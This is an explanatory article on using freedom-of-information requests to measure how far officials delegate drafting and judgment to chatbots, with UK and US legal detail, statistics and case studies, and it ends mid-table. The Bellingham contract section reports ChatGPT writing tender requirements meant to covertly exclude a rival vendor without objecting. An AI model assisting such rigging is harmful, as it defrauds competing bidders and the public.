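# Public records requests as a way to measure how far governments delegate to AI

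## What is a public records request, and what would it measure about AI?

A public records request is a legal demand to a public body for documents it holds. In the United Kingdom and many other countries, people call it a freedom of information (FOI) request. The United States passed its federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966. Australia, Canada and New Zealand followed in 1982 and the UK in 2000, according to *Freedom of Information (FOI) as a data collection tool for social scientists* (Clifton-Sprigg, James and Vujić, 2020). Since 2025, journalists and researchers have used these laws to obtain officials' conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT.

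Officials' conversations with AI systems are evidence of how much writing and deciding officials delegate to AI. The conversations can give journalists good stories, but whether they can also support a fair measurement depends on how public records laws work and exactly what we want to measure.

### How a request works

Almost anyone may make a public records request. The US FOIA gives the right to "any person", which includes foreign nationals, associations and universities, according to the National Archives' *FOIA Resources*. The business guide *The Freedom of Information (FOI) Act* explains that the UK right applies regardless of age, nationality or country of residence. British officials are also supposed to ignore who is asking and why.

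The laws differ much more in who must answer. FOIA covers the federal executive branch, which came to 117 agencies in the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary*. Congress, the federal courts and many White House offices fall outside it. So do cities, counties and local police, which answer under their own state's law. Clifton-Sprigg and colleagues report that the UK Act covers an estimated 100,000 bodies, from ministries to schools. A study of American city governments would therefore involve dozens of different laws, and a difference in results between two states might come from those laws rather than from how the cities use AI.

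The requester describes the records and the public body searches for them. Officials need not create anything new, and the National Archives' *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* rules out any duty to analyse data or answer research questions. An agency that never counted its ChatGPT-written letters therefore need not answer "How many of your letters did ChatGPT write last year?" Getting numbers is somewhat easier under UK law. *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)*, guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discusses a 2007 case in which a tribunal found that the Ministry of Justice held a statistic because staff could have compiled it from the case files. By the same logic, a council holds its monthly number of chatbot prompts if its software stores the raw data and staff can count the prompts within the cost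 limit.

UK requests are free, but a body may refuse one if it estimates that the work would cost more than £600 (for central government, legislatures and the armed forces) or £450 (for everyone else). Staff time is counted at £25 an hour, so the limits are 24 and 18 hours. They were still in force in October 2026, although the government had suggested lowering them, as Miller (2026) noted in *Freedom of Information in the news*. The estimate can include time spent finding out whether the body holds the information, then locating, retrieving and extracting it, but not time spent blacking out exempt passages.

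Suppose a council has 300 chatbot users and needs ten minutes to export each one's history. Exporting them all would take 50 hours, and the council may refuse. A random sample of 100 users would take under 17 hours, which is within the cost limit. Sending three requests for 100 users each probably won't work, because the regulations let a body combine the costs of related requests from one person or from people acting together. Redaction time doesn't count toward the limit, but chat histories full of residents' names could take a very long time to redact, and the ICO tells bodies that a "grossly oppressive burden" may make a request vexatious, which is a separate ground for refusal. Poor filing also hurts the requester, because tribunals have held that the estimate should reflect how a body actually keeps its records, even when it keeps them badly.

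FOIA charges fees, whereas the UK caps the cost of answering a request. Under the U.S. Code, commercial requesters pay for search, review and copying. Universities and news media pay only for copying, with the first hundred pages free, and an agency must reduce or waive even that fee when disclosure would contribute significantly to public understanding of government and the requester's interest is not mainly commercial. Fees are therefore a small obstacle to an academic study of federal agencies, and delay is a bigger one. The law allows 20 working days for a decision, plus ten in unusual circumstances, but large requests often take months or years, according to FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics*. The UK deadline is also 20 working days, with extensions for some cases. Central government bodies there met their deadlines for 89% of requests in early 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom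 of Information statistics* (2026).

An exemption is a legal ground for withholding all or part of a record. FOIA has nine. The fifth matters most here because courts read it to include a deliberative exemption, which protects the drafts, advice and discussion that come before a decision. An official's conversation with a chatbot while thinking through a decision can closely resemble such discussion. Other exemptions protect personal privacy, trade secrets and law enforcement. UK officials cite the exemption for personal information far more than any other. North Carolina, to take one state, spreads its exceptions across separate statutes on matters such as criminal investigations and social services.

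US agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, so one exempt passage does not usually keep a whole document from being released. They must also normally mark how much they deleted and under which exemption, so a researcher can at least measure how much is missing.

Someone who is refused can appeal. In the US, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and can then go to a federal court, where the agency has to justify withholding the records and the judge may read them in private. A requester can also appeal a no-records reply, which states that the body holds no matching records. In the UK, the requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the ICO, whose *How to access information from a public authority* (2026) explains both steps. No court had published a ruling on chatbot conversations by September 2026,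 according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026).

### The records worth asking for

The most obvious records to request are chat logs, the stored prompts and replies from a person's chatbot sessions. *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), a post on Coates' Canons, a University of North Carolina blog about local government law, interprets North Carolina law to mean that an official's prompts are records "made" in the course of public business and the chatbot's outputs are records "received". Several more routine kinds of records are also relevant to AI use.

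| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | What an official asked, what came back, how often they tried again | What the official did with the reply; sessions on other accounts |
| Account and licence lists | Who has access | Whether they use it |
| Usage counts | How often staff use a tool, and the trend | What they use it for |
| Policies | What staff may do | What staff do |
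| Contracts | Which tools the body bought, at what price | Free tools that nobody bought |
| Drafts | How a text changed before adoption | Who or what wrote the first version, unless a log survives too |

Only the chat log shows an official delegating work to the AI, and it ends when the official copies the reply. To find out what happened to the text after that, someone has to compare the log with the finished document.

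### Delegation as a scale

"Using AI" covers everything from checking a spelling to refusing someone a licence. It helps to put the uses in order. Take an officer who handles applications to sell food on the street:

1. **Looking something up.** The officer asks a chatbot which rule sets the minimum distance from a school.
2. **Polishing an official's text.** The officer writes a refusal letter and asks for plainer wording.
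3. **Drafting from instructions.** The officer has decided to refuse because the pitch is too close to a school, and has the chatbot write the letter.
4. **Recommending.** The officer pastes in the application and asks whether to grant it.
5. **Deciding subject to a check.** The system marks every application "grant" or "refuse" and the officer approves each result.
6. **Deciding unchecked.** The results go straight to the applicants.

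The important distinction is between the first three steps and the later ones. In the first three, the officer may delegate drafting, which means having an AI system write text whose content an official has already decided. From the fourth step on, the officer may also be delegating judgment, which means letting the system settle a question of fact, law, priority or value that an official would otherwise decide. How much judgment is delegated depends on how carefully the officer considers each case. An officer who asks for a recommendation and then thinks the case through has delegated little, while one who approves 200 results in ten minutes has delegated nearly everything, whatever the procedure is called.

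Tasks below the break can also delegate some judgment. If the officer asks for "a refusal letter with reasons" and gives no reasons, the chatbot picks them, and the applicant will have to answer them on appeal. Even a lookup can settle a point of law if nobody checks the rulebook afterwards. The amount of text a machine wrote is therefore a poor measure of how much judgment was delegated. Coates' Canons describes a thread (a single conversation within a log) that a reporter obtained in Washington State, in which a city employee asked ChatGPT for tender requirements that would exclude a particular vendor. The request looks improper, but the thread is mostly drafting, because the employee had already chosen whom to exclude and ChatGPT supplied the wording and perhaps some of the criteria. Asking "which of these two candidates should we hire?" could delegate much more, even if the reply is one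 word.

### How much of what?

The question "How much do governments use AI?" has several possible target quantities, which are the exact numbers a study could try to estimate. Suppose a region has 50 councils and 50,000 staff, who produce a million documents and 200,000 formal decisions a year. At least one person uses a chatbot for work in 45 of the councils, and 10,000 staff do so overall. Chatbots write the first draft of 40,000 documents, and officials adopt a chatbot's recommendation without much thought in 400 decisions. The share of bodies using AI is then 90%, the share of staff 20%, the share of documents 4% and the share of decisions 0.2%. All four figures are correct, and a journalist could put any of them in a headline.

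Logs measure some of these shares better than others. For the share of bodies, one genuine thread proves that a council uses AI, though a council's empty reply doesn't prove that it doesn't. For the share of staff, a study needs a headcount and logs or usage counts for every account, and the result is a minimum because some people use private accounts. The share of documents is harder to measure. Logs can show how many documents used AI once someone has matched the AI's replies to finished texts, but the total has to come from a register of everything the council produced. Measuring the share of decisions also requires the case files and some argument about what the official would have decided alone.

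A log directly gives the share of *threads* at each step of the scale, but this share doesn't reflect how much each thread matters. If an official opens forty threads to polish emails and one to choose a contractor, about 2% of the threads involve judgment, even though the contract may matter more than all the emails together.

### Bias and random error

An estimate can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error comes from which bodies or threads happen to be in the sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias shifts the estimate in one direction, however large the sample. Suppose 40% of councils use chatbots, and 80% of non-users answer a request but only 40% of users do. Of 1,000 councils asked, 480 non-users and 160 users reply, so use appears to be 160 out of 640, or 25%. The standard error, which measures random error, is about 1.7 percentage points. Asking 10,000 councils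 would reduce it to about 0.5, but the estimate would still be 25%. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in the mean squared error, which is bias² + variance, where the variance is the square of the standard error. With 1,000 requests, the 15-point bias contributes 225 and the variance about 3.

### Where the evidence goes missing

Between an official's use of a chatbot and a researcher's spreadsheet, evidence can disappear at four stages.

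The first is that no record exists, because the tool saved nothing or somebody lawfully deleted it. According to Coates' Canons, North Carolina's retention schedules let officials destroy many drafts and working papers once the final version is approved, but officials may have to keep a chatbot conversation that was used in a hiring decision.

At the second stage, the record exists but the search misses it, perhaps because it is in an employee's personal account. The requester can't tell the first two stages apart, because both end in a no-records reply. According to the Cabinet Office, UK central government gave that reply to 3,932 of the 20,592 requests (19%) it received in the first quarter of 2026.

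Third, the request may get no substantive answer. In the same quarter, 1,602 requests were still waiting when the count was taken, and public bodies had refused another 2,196 because of cost. For some of those refused requests, there may also have been nothing to find. Another 2,010 requests needed clarification first, partly because of how people worded them.

The fourth stage is withholding. Bodies used exemptions to withhold some or all of the content in 5,253 cases, which left 5,380 requests, 26% of the total, granted in full. These figures cover requests on all subjects, and more than a quarter of the requests went to the National Archives in London, so they can't be used to forecast the results of requests for chat logs. They do give a rough idea of how much can be lost between a request and a full release.

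If four-fifths of the relevant threads survived each stage, about 41% would reach the researcher. That would be a good sample if the missing threads resembled the rest, but there are reasons to think they may differ. Rules like North Carolina's allow drafting threads to be deleted early, which would make the use of AI for judgment look more common than it is. The deliberative exemption would have the opposite effect because it protects advice given before a decision, which is where a chatbot's recommendations would be. These two biases may not cancel out.

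## What have requests for officials' chatbot records turned up?

Requests for chat logs have so far produced seven prompts from a British minister, thousands of pages from cities in Washington State, a research collection of 3,216 threads, and a Georgia city manager's entire ChatGPT history. Many other requests produced nothing. The results depend a great deal on whose chats requesters ask for and how they word the request.

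### Ministers

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT in his job. In January 2025 Chris Stokel-Walker, a reporter writing for New Scientist, asked Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for a full export of Kyle's ChatGPT history. DSIT's *Response* (2025) refused the request on cost grounds. Officials explained that an export contains a web page showing the conversations, a data file about them, and any attachments. Kyle had mixed personal and official chats in one account, and the law covered only the official ones. Officials estimated that making the data file readable and picking out the official material would take more than the 24 hours allowed.

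The same letter said that staff could stay within the limit if Stokel-Walker instead requested a plain text copy of the prompts and replies from Kyle's work as Secretary of State, which they could take from the web page. He sent the narrower request that day and received the chats four weeks later.

DSIT's *Response* of 11 March 2025 contains seven prompts with their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts a minister with his responsibilities should appear on, and which of those had the most listeners. He also asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, asked twice what digital inclusion means, and wanted simple explanations of antimatter and of "quantum". Most of these were lookups, the lowest step on the scale of delegation. The question about businesses came closest to policy advice. ChatGPT listed ten causes, including a lack of government support, then added five remedies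 Kyle hadn't asked for, such as grants and training programmes. The release doesn't show what he did with them.

The released text also doesn't show when Kyle wrote the prompts or where one thread ends and another begins. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* said Kyle regularly used the chatbot for work, but seven undated prompts from about seven months in office can't establish that. DSIT also decided which chats were official, and a reader can't tell how many it left out or how close those came to counting as official.

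Other people soon sent DSIT their own requests. One person asked only for a copy of Stokel-Walker's request and the reply, which DSIT treated as already public. The requests for actual chats went as follows.

| Date of request (2025) | Records requested | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Full export of Kyle's ChatGPT history | Refused on cost |
| 11 February | Kyle's official prompts and replies, in plain text | Seven prompts released |
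| 14 March | Official chats of four other DSIT ministers, with ChatGPT or other AI systems | Refused as vexatious |
| 17 March | Ministers' ChatGPT conversations through government email accounts since December 2024 | No information held |
| 19 March | Official ChatGPT prompts and replies of all DSIT ministers since July 2024 | Kyle's already public; none from the others |
| 29 March | Chatbot records of DSIT employees | Refused |
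| 1 April | Chatbot records of all UK ministers | Refused on cost |

The seven requests produced one new release, and two of the answers seem to conflict. In its *Response* of 10 April 2025 to the request of 19 March, DSIT said that ministers other than Kyle had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity. In its *Response* (2025) to the request of 14 March, sent the same day, DSIT said that it held the chats of four of those ministers but that releasing them would be too much work. The answers could both be true if the four had used another chatbot, since only the request of 14 March covered systems other than ChatGPT.

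A clerical explanation seems at least as likely to me as any real use by the four ministers.

The refusal refers to "Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history", which the requester had not mentioned. It also suggests narrowing a part of the request about an email subject line, but the request had no such part. Officials had probably reused text from another letter. A researcher who coded this reply as "records exist but withheld" could easily be wrong.

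The reply about government email accounts is also easy to misread. In *FOI2025-00220* (2025), DSIT said it held nothing, although it had released Kyle's official chats a month earlier. Kyle may have used an account under another address, or the seven prompts may have dated from before December. The broadest requests also produced no records. DSIT refused the one for its own employees' records in *FOI2025-00257* (2025), and in its *Response* (2025) to the request about all UK ministers, it said that even finding out whether it held such records would cost too much.

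In Scotland, someone asked for every query that ministers had put to ChatGPT since the start of 2024. Officials checked the access logs of government-managed devices and found no visits, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* (2025). But the government keeps those logs for only six months and replied in late April 2025, so the check could hardly have covered anything before late October 2024. It also didn't cover phones or laptops that the government doesn't manage.

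A later request covered all the main chatbots, and the Scottish Government (2025) replied that it had no transcripts because ministers had confirmed that they don't use such tools for government business. Special advisers gave the same assurance, according to the Scottish Government's *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* (2025). The UK's Office for National Statistics said it held no prompts from Sir Ian Diamond as National Statistician because he did not use such services (*FOI reference* FOI-2025-2695). These replies are based largely on what the officials said about themselves, so they are closer to survey answers than to the results of a records search.

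Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business either, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). Both use AI privately, Narayan for "core research" among other things. A government spokesperson added that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct. This support may matter more than the ministers' own use, because staff write their letters and briefings. A request limited to a minister's own chats leaves out the people most likely to delegate drafting to AI.

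### City staff

Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX in Washington State, asked for the staff's chats as well. He requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities and received thousands of pages (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*). He focused on Bellingham and Everett because they responded fastest and most fully. Seattle was still sending its records in instalments when he published.

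Sanford took the volume of records as a sign of widespread use. Page counts are weak evidence of that, because a few heavy users can fill thousands of pages. The range of users is better evidence, since the logs came from managers and junior staff in nearly every department in both cities. A caption in the second article in the series, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025), mentions dozens of logs from the two cities. If each log is one employee's history, dozens of employees used ChatGPT.

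Most of the chats were mundane. Staff used ChatGPT to debug code, format spreadsheets and summarise meeting notes, and many had it improve the tone of their emails. One employee in Everett wanted a letter in the mayor's voice to sound "less aggressive". Some used the chatbot like a search engine, asking about government funding or how local legislation works.

Officials also used ChatGPT a great deal to draft social media posts, speeches, press releases, grant applications, job descriptions and replies to residents. When an elderly man in Bellingham wrote that he couldn't afford his utility bills, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". In Everett, a three-sentence prompt produced the mayor's entire letter asking a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill on police drones. Everett had told staff in July 2024 to label AI-generated material released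 to the public for policy decisions, but none of the records Sanford reviewed disclosed any AI use, so without the logs outsiders would have had to guess from the style.

Some employees asked for something closer to judgment. A planner in Bellingham gave ChatGPT parts of the city's comprehensive plan, which guides its future development, and asked how to update them. An employee in Everett uploaded a draft law on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider. Others had the chatbot sort public comments by theme or write the criteria for scoring bids. These requests fall around the fourth step of the scale, where an official asks for a recommendation. In several threads, staff caught errors in the chatbot's answers and objected.

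The logs also contained many requests unrelated to the city's work, including help with cover letters for other jobs, essays for a college class, and a polite way to decline a birthday party. DSIT removed Kyle's personal chats before release, but the Washington cities left at least some personal chats in. This difference affects any percentage calculated from the logs. If 20 of an employee's 100 threads are requests for policy advice and 40 are personal, policy advice makes up 20% of all the threads but 33% once the personal ones are removed. A study that combines records from several places has to treat personal chats the same way in all of them.

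Sanford's requests returned no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, told him that she had used ChatGPT and Claude as mayor, but without logging in, so the services had saved no history for her. Her assistant's log survived, and it showed that the assistant had asked ChatGPT to write a letter from Lund supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's. A request for the mayor's own chats, like the one for Kyle's, would have missed the letter's origin.

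### The Bellingham contract

The request that Coates' Canons cites, for tender terms that would exclude a vendor, came from Bellingham and led to an official inquiry. In early 2025 a Bellingham employee was managing the replacement of the city's utility billing software. After demonstrations from several companies, the employee told a colleague that everyone strongly preferred VertexOne's product. The employee then tried to avoid a competitive tender, but the purchasing manager insisted on the standard procedure. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) uses the employee's chats to trace what happened next.

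On 13 March the employee gave ChatGPT an old tender document and asked for a new one in the same style. Bidders would also have to fill in a long checklist of requirements, and the employee asked for some that would "favor" VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity. ChatGPT suggested five, and two of them went into the final checklist word for word. The employee then asked it to tailor another requirement to exclude Origin SmartCity "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT wrote one against software that relies on a third party's platform, having said earlier that part of Origin's product did. This requirement also went in unchanged, and ChatGPT did not object to any of the requests.

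Thirteen companies applied. The selection committee, which included the employee, gave VertexOne 275 points and Origin SmartCity 190, and the city signed a five-year, $2.7 million contract with VertexOne. Origin had bid about $1 million less. When the reporters asked about the chats in December 2025, the city brought in an independent investigator and said it expected the investigation to finish in early 2026. Lund called the allegations very serious but said there was more context than the records showed.

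It's hard to say how much ChatGPT affected the outcome. At least 16 of the checklist's 350 requirements (under 5%) matched its output word for word, though a single requirement can rule a bidder out. VertexOne might well have won anyway, because the employee and apparently several colleagues preferred it before anyone wrote the checklist, and every committee member gave it full marks on everything except cost.

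The chats are much better evidence of what the employee intended. Andrew Hamilton, a procurement fraud lawyer, told KNKX that cases like this usually come to light through a whistleblower, because officials can disguise a biased requirement as a technical one. Here the employee had typed the purpose into the prompt. The employee had also pasted draft emails into ChatGPT, which let the reporters trace the project back to before the tender. Neither the finished checklist nor a count of how often the employee used ChatGPT would show any of this.

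We can't tell from this case how common such behaviour is, because reporters read logs to find stories and publish the most striking ones. To estimate a rate, someone would have to classify a random sample of contracting threads.

### Attempts to repeat the Washington request

After Sanford's stories appeared, journalists elsewhere sent similar requests. Sanford said in Cascade PBS's *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide* that some published stories and others had trouble getting the records. Reporters in Chattanooga, Tennessee, obtained many chatbot records and found that officials had used AI to write the city's AI policy. Sanford had found the same thing in Bellingham. He also said that a group at Stanford University was planning to build a shared collection of government chat logs by sending hundreds of requests to state, federal and foreign bodies.

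Pennsylvania was much less forthcoming. In 2025 the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs. The governor's office rejected the requests, calling the chats personal working notes and internal deliberations, and the state's independent Office of Open Records largely agreed, according to WPSU (2026). In Kentucky, Louisville's metro government refused a direct request for its employees' logs. The state attorney general's office upheld the refusal but based its reasoning on Louisville's particular AI policy, as *"Preliminary" by Policy?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, explains.

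Other requests are still pending. On 3 January 2026, foiaday (2026), a newsletter about filing a records request every day of the year, asked the Chicago police, the Illinois State Police and the Cook County Sheriff's Office for chatbot logs. The request took some of its wording from Sanford's and covered every ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot session that employees had held on employer-owned devices or used in their jobs since the start of 2024. It also included instructions for exporting the chats. As of a later issue, the newsletter was still waiting.

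These outcomes are hard to tally because nobody keeps a list of attempts. Reporters write about requests that produce thousands of pages, but often have no story when they get a form letter, so the published cases probably make requests look more productive than they are. WITF's failure did become news, because it raised a legal question.

### A collection from five states

*GovChat*, a 2026 research paper, has the widest coverage so far. The researchers used press releases and public records requests to study chatbots in American government. They catalogued deployments in 53 federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments, and assembled 3,216 chatbot threads from 2023 to 2026. The threads come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota, and the researchers describe the collection as the first of its kind.

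The catalogue records which governments have adopted a chatbot, while the threads show actual use. The catalogue likely misses a lot of local use, since the US has tens of thousands of local governments and many never issue a press release about software. The threads cover only 15 places, none of which is a federal agency.

The researchers compared the officials' prompts with existing public collections of chatbot conversations. Officials often used chatbots for ordinary office work, such as drafting emails, but also for some distinctly governmental tasks.

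| Task | Threads | Share of 3,216 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy analysis | 651 | 20.2% |
| Contracting | 508 | 15.8% |
| Public outreach | 319 | 9.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives the last share as 9%, but 319 out of 3,216 is 9.9%.)

If no thread counts under more than one heading, these tasks make up 46% of the collection. Kyle's seven prompts gave a very different impression, and the figure suggests that the Washington threads on policy and contracts were not outliers. But the categories describe what a thread is about, not whether the official delegated judgment. Asking a chatbot to fix the grammar of a contract notice and asking it to pick the winning bidder would both count as contracting. The researchers list the delegation of "value-laden judgment" among the risks they found, along with factual errors and misstatements of law, but they don't give its share in the abstract.

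The shares are also less precise than they would be if the 3,216 threads were independent. In that case, the standard error on the 20.2% for policy analysis would be about 0.7 percentage points. But threads from one city come from the same few departments, and often from the same people, so they tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of threads per jurisdiction and *ρ* measures how alike those threads are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). With 15 equal batches, *m* is about 214. Even a *ρ* of 0.05 would multiply the variance by nearly 12 and raise the standard error to about 2.4 points.

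Unequal batches can distort the results further. Suppose one jurisdiction supplied 1,974 of the threads and the other 14 supplied the remaining 1,242. If policy analysis made up 40% of the threads from the first jurisdiction and 10% from each of the others, it would make up 28% of the whole collection but, on average, only 12% of a jurisdiction's threads.

How the 15 jurisdictions entered the collection matters more than either calculation. The abstract omits how many requests the researchers sent and how many failed. If 20 governments received requests and 15 released threads, the collection would represent those 20 fairly well, but if 300 received them, it would mostly reflect the kind of government that releases chat logs.

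### One official's complete history

The 1,974 in that example is the number of ChatGPT sessions that one real official handed over. In autumn 2026 Steven Hsieh, a reporter for the AI news publication Transformer, sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for transcripts of chatbot sessions used to help write laws. When Transformer published his *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* in November 2026, some governments had refused on grounds of legal privilege and many were still searching. A handful had sent screenshots of a few chats. If a handful means about five, roughly one government in twenty had released anything, though that share could rise as the searches finish.

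The exception was Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 people. Spell exported the entire history of his free ChatGPT account, from November 2023 to September 2026. He averaged about 56 sessions a month. Spell told Hsieh that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work, and he often covers jobs that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer.

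On 23 December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT data centre regulations proposed in DeKalb County, elsewhere in Georgia, and told it to rewrite them as an ordinance for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. Less than three months later the city council passed the ordinance by three votes to none. ChatGPT had written and edited most of it, including the preamble, the standards for water and noise, and the rules for testing generators. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and said they didn't know who had put it together.

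Spell had decided that Kingsland needed an ordinance, and he chose what to model it on. Knowing who wrote the sentences isn't enough to establish whether he also used his own judgment on how much noise a data centre may make, or left that to DeKalb's text or to ChatGPT.

Hsieh writes that some or most of the language in a typical recent Kingsland ordinance probably came from ChatGPT. Kingsland is one of the few places where someone could measure this. The city code lists the ordinances adopted since November 2023, and Spell's export should contain every session he didn't delete. A researcher could check each ordinance against the export and report the share that began as a ChatGPT draft in Spell's account. That share can't be calculated from the other governments' screenshots, because an official chose which chats to show and outsiders don't know how many there were.

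However, one city's share would not describe other cities. Spell is an unusually heavy user in a thinly staffed city hall, and he was unusually willing to release everything, including a chat in which he asked for help rewording an email so it wouldn't sound as if the city had broken the law. Other officials may have had similar chats and refused to release them, or they may have had none. Hsieh's results can't show which is true.

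His account was also free, as were most of those in Everett, which had paid for only four ChatGPT subscriptions. A researcher who asked Kingsland for its AI contracts would therefore not have found the tool that drafted its data centre law.

### How much each effort produced

The results are in different units that can't be converted into one another. Sanford counted pages, *GovChat* counts threads, Hsieh counted sessions and DSIT released individual prompts. A session in an export is roughly a thread, but a page might hold a whole conversation or part of one reply. Kyle's seven prompts came from at most six threads, because his question about which podcast had the most listeners followed on from the first. In the table, "unknown" means no published figure was found, and the answers are those reported by the time of publication.

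| Effort | Requests sent | Bodies that released chats | Volume released |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Scientist, UK, 2025 | 2, to one department | 1 | 7 prompts with replies |
| Sanford, Washington State, 2025 | Number unknown, to nearly a dozen cities | At least 2; full number unknown | Thousands of pages |
| *GovChat*, five US states, 2026 | Unknown | 15 jurisdictions in the collection | 3,216 threads |
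| Transformer, US local governments, 2026 | Over 150, to over 120 governments | Kingsland and a handful of others | 1,974 sessions and some screenshots |
| WITF, Pennsylvania, 2025 | Number unknown, to over two dozen agencies | Unknown; the state refused and largely won the appeals | Unknown |
| Requests about Scottish ministers and advisers, 2025 | 3, one of them reviewed | 0; all no-records replies | None |
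| foiaday, Illinois police, 2026 | 3 | 0; still waiting | None |
| Chattanooga reporters, Tennessee | Unknown | 1 | Unknown |

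## Which uses of AI leave a record that a request can reach?

A request can reach an official's AI chat only if the chat legally counts as a record, still exists, and someone at the public body finds it. Outside the US federal government, most guidance so far treats these chats as records. Unsaved and overlooked chats are probably the bigger problem.

### Are prompts and replies records?

In Washington State, chats with generative AI are public records if they relate to public business. The advice in Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) covers both prompts and replies, in personal and official accounts. An employee who uses a private ChatGPT account for city work must therefore keep those chats as public records.

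Coates' Canons interprets North Carolina law in much the same way. Since the chats usually sit on a company's servers, a city might argue that it doesn't have them. Charlotte made a similar argument in a case that ended in 2023. The city had hired Ernst & Young to survey its council members, and it claimed that the answers were not city records because they existed only on the firm's servers. The state's Court of Appeals disagreed, noting that the contract entitled the city to the data on request. The same reasoning arguably applies to chats that an official can retrieve at any time, although a chatbot's terms of use may be less explicit than Charlotte's contract. In *Public Records Act Meets AI*, Choi (2026) expects California's law to cover prompts because employees "prepare" them and replies because agencies "use" them.

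The UK regulator, the ICO, takes the same view. According to its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the Freedom of Information Act covers prompts and replies from work, and officials must search a chatbot's saved conversations when a request covers them. The ICO announced this guidance in May 2026 in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI generated FOI requests*, so the public bodies that answered requests in 2025 didn't have it.

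US federal agencies have more room to treat chats as non-records. Using AI does not in itself create a federal record, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). A chat probably becomes one if officials save it in an agency system and use it for official business. If it stays only on the servers behind ChatGPT or Claude, the agency has not necessarily "received" it. A history that an employee keeps only to jog their memory is probably a personal file. These distinctions could affect many chats, since an official counted over 3.4 million AI users across the government in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

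The guidance interprets the Federal Records Act, which governs what agencies must keep, not FOIA, which governs what they must release. A court might still order an agency to release a chat it had no duty to keep. But agencies can delete non-records without the approval they need to delete records, so the chat may be gone by then. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use.

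The federal approach could also make officials look more dependent on AI than they are, because results that nobody acts on are probably non-records. Suppose an official asks a chatbot for recommendations in ten separate chats, follows four and ignores six. If the official deletes the six ignored chats, anyone who reads the rest will see only recommendations that the official followed.

### Why a chat is not quite a search query

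Before Peter Kyle's chats came out, British public bodies had released emails and WhatsApp messages but not search-engine queries, according to the communications firm SEC Newgate. It was unclear whether a chatbot prompt was more like a message or a search query.

The contrast is weaker in Washington State. In *Belenski v. Jefferson County* (2015), an appeals court there held that automatic logs of county computers' internet use were public records. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, infers in *Open the Pod Bay Doors* that search histories are probably records too. But officials don't have to keep browsing histories for any set time, and MRSC thinks the same is probably true of prompts on their own.

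A chat usually contains much more than a search history. Each entry in a search history is a few words long, and the researcher has to guess what the official read next. A chat includes the AI's full answer, and often a draft or a resident's email that the official pasted in. If the official then puts the answer into an ordinance, the chat is part of how the ordinance came about, and Washington's rules for keeping such material may apply to it.

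### Chats that nobody saved

Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, left no chat history because she used chatbots without logging in. She told Sanford that she found AI helpful for routine emails, proclamations and public speaking. Washington law requires officials to keep most types of records, but Lund said this work was "transitory", a category that officials may delete as soon as they no longer need it. Whether she was right depends on what she used each chat for, which nobody can check now. She said she now makes sure to log in.

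In *Navigating the Digital Tide*, the law firm Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt warns Washington's ports that an employee who closes a browser tab may permanently lose a conversation, and suggests that they consider requiring staff to log in. Even logging in may not preserve every conversation, because some chatbots let users turn off their history or open a temporary chat that never appears in it.

These gaps probably hide a lot of lookups and polishing, because people are more likely to skip logging in for a quick question than for a long project. An official who wants advice on something sensitive also has a reason to leave no history, so some delegation of judgment may go unrecorded too. Lund's case doesn't help us tell the two apart, because we have only her description of what she asked.

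Free accounts can leave a useful record. Lee Spell's export from Kingsland came from one, and it was complete enough to show that ChatGPT produced an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and that the policy passed four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). However, an employer may have no way to open or export free and personal accounts. The chats then reach a requester only if the employee cooperates, and an employee who changes jobs keeps the account.

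### Chats that officials may delete

How long officials must keep a chat usually depends on its subject and purpose. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) treats a chat as transitory if the official used AI as a sounding board, but not if the chat helped to develop an ordinance. King County, which includes Seattle, lists many more cases in its *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026).

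| What the chat was for | Minimum time to keep it |
|---|---|
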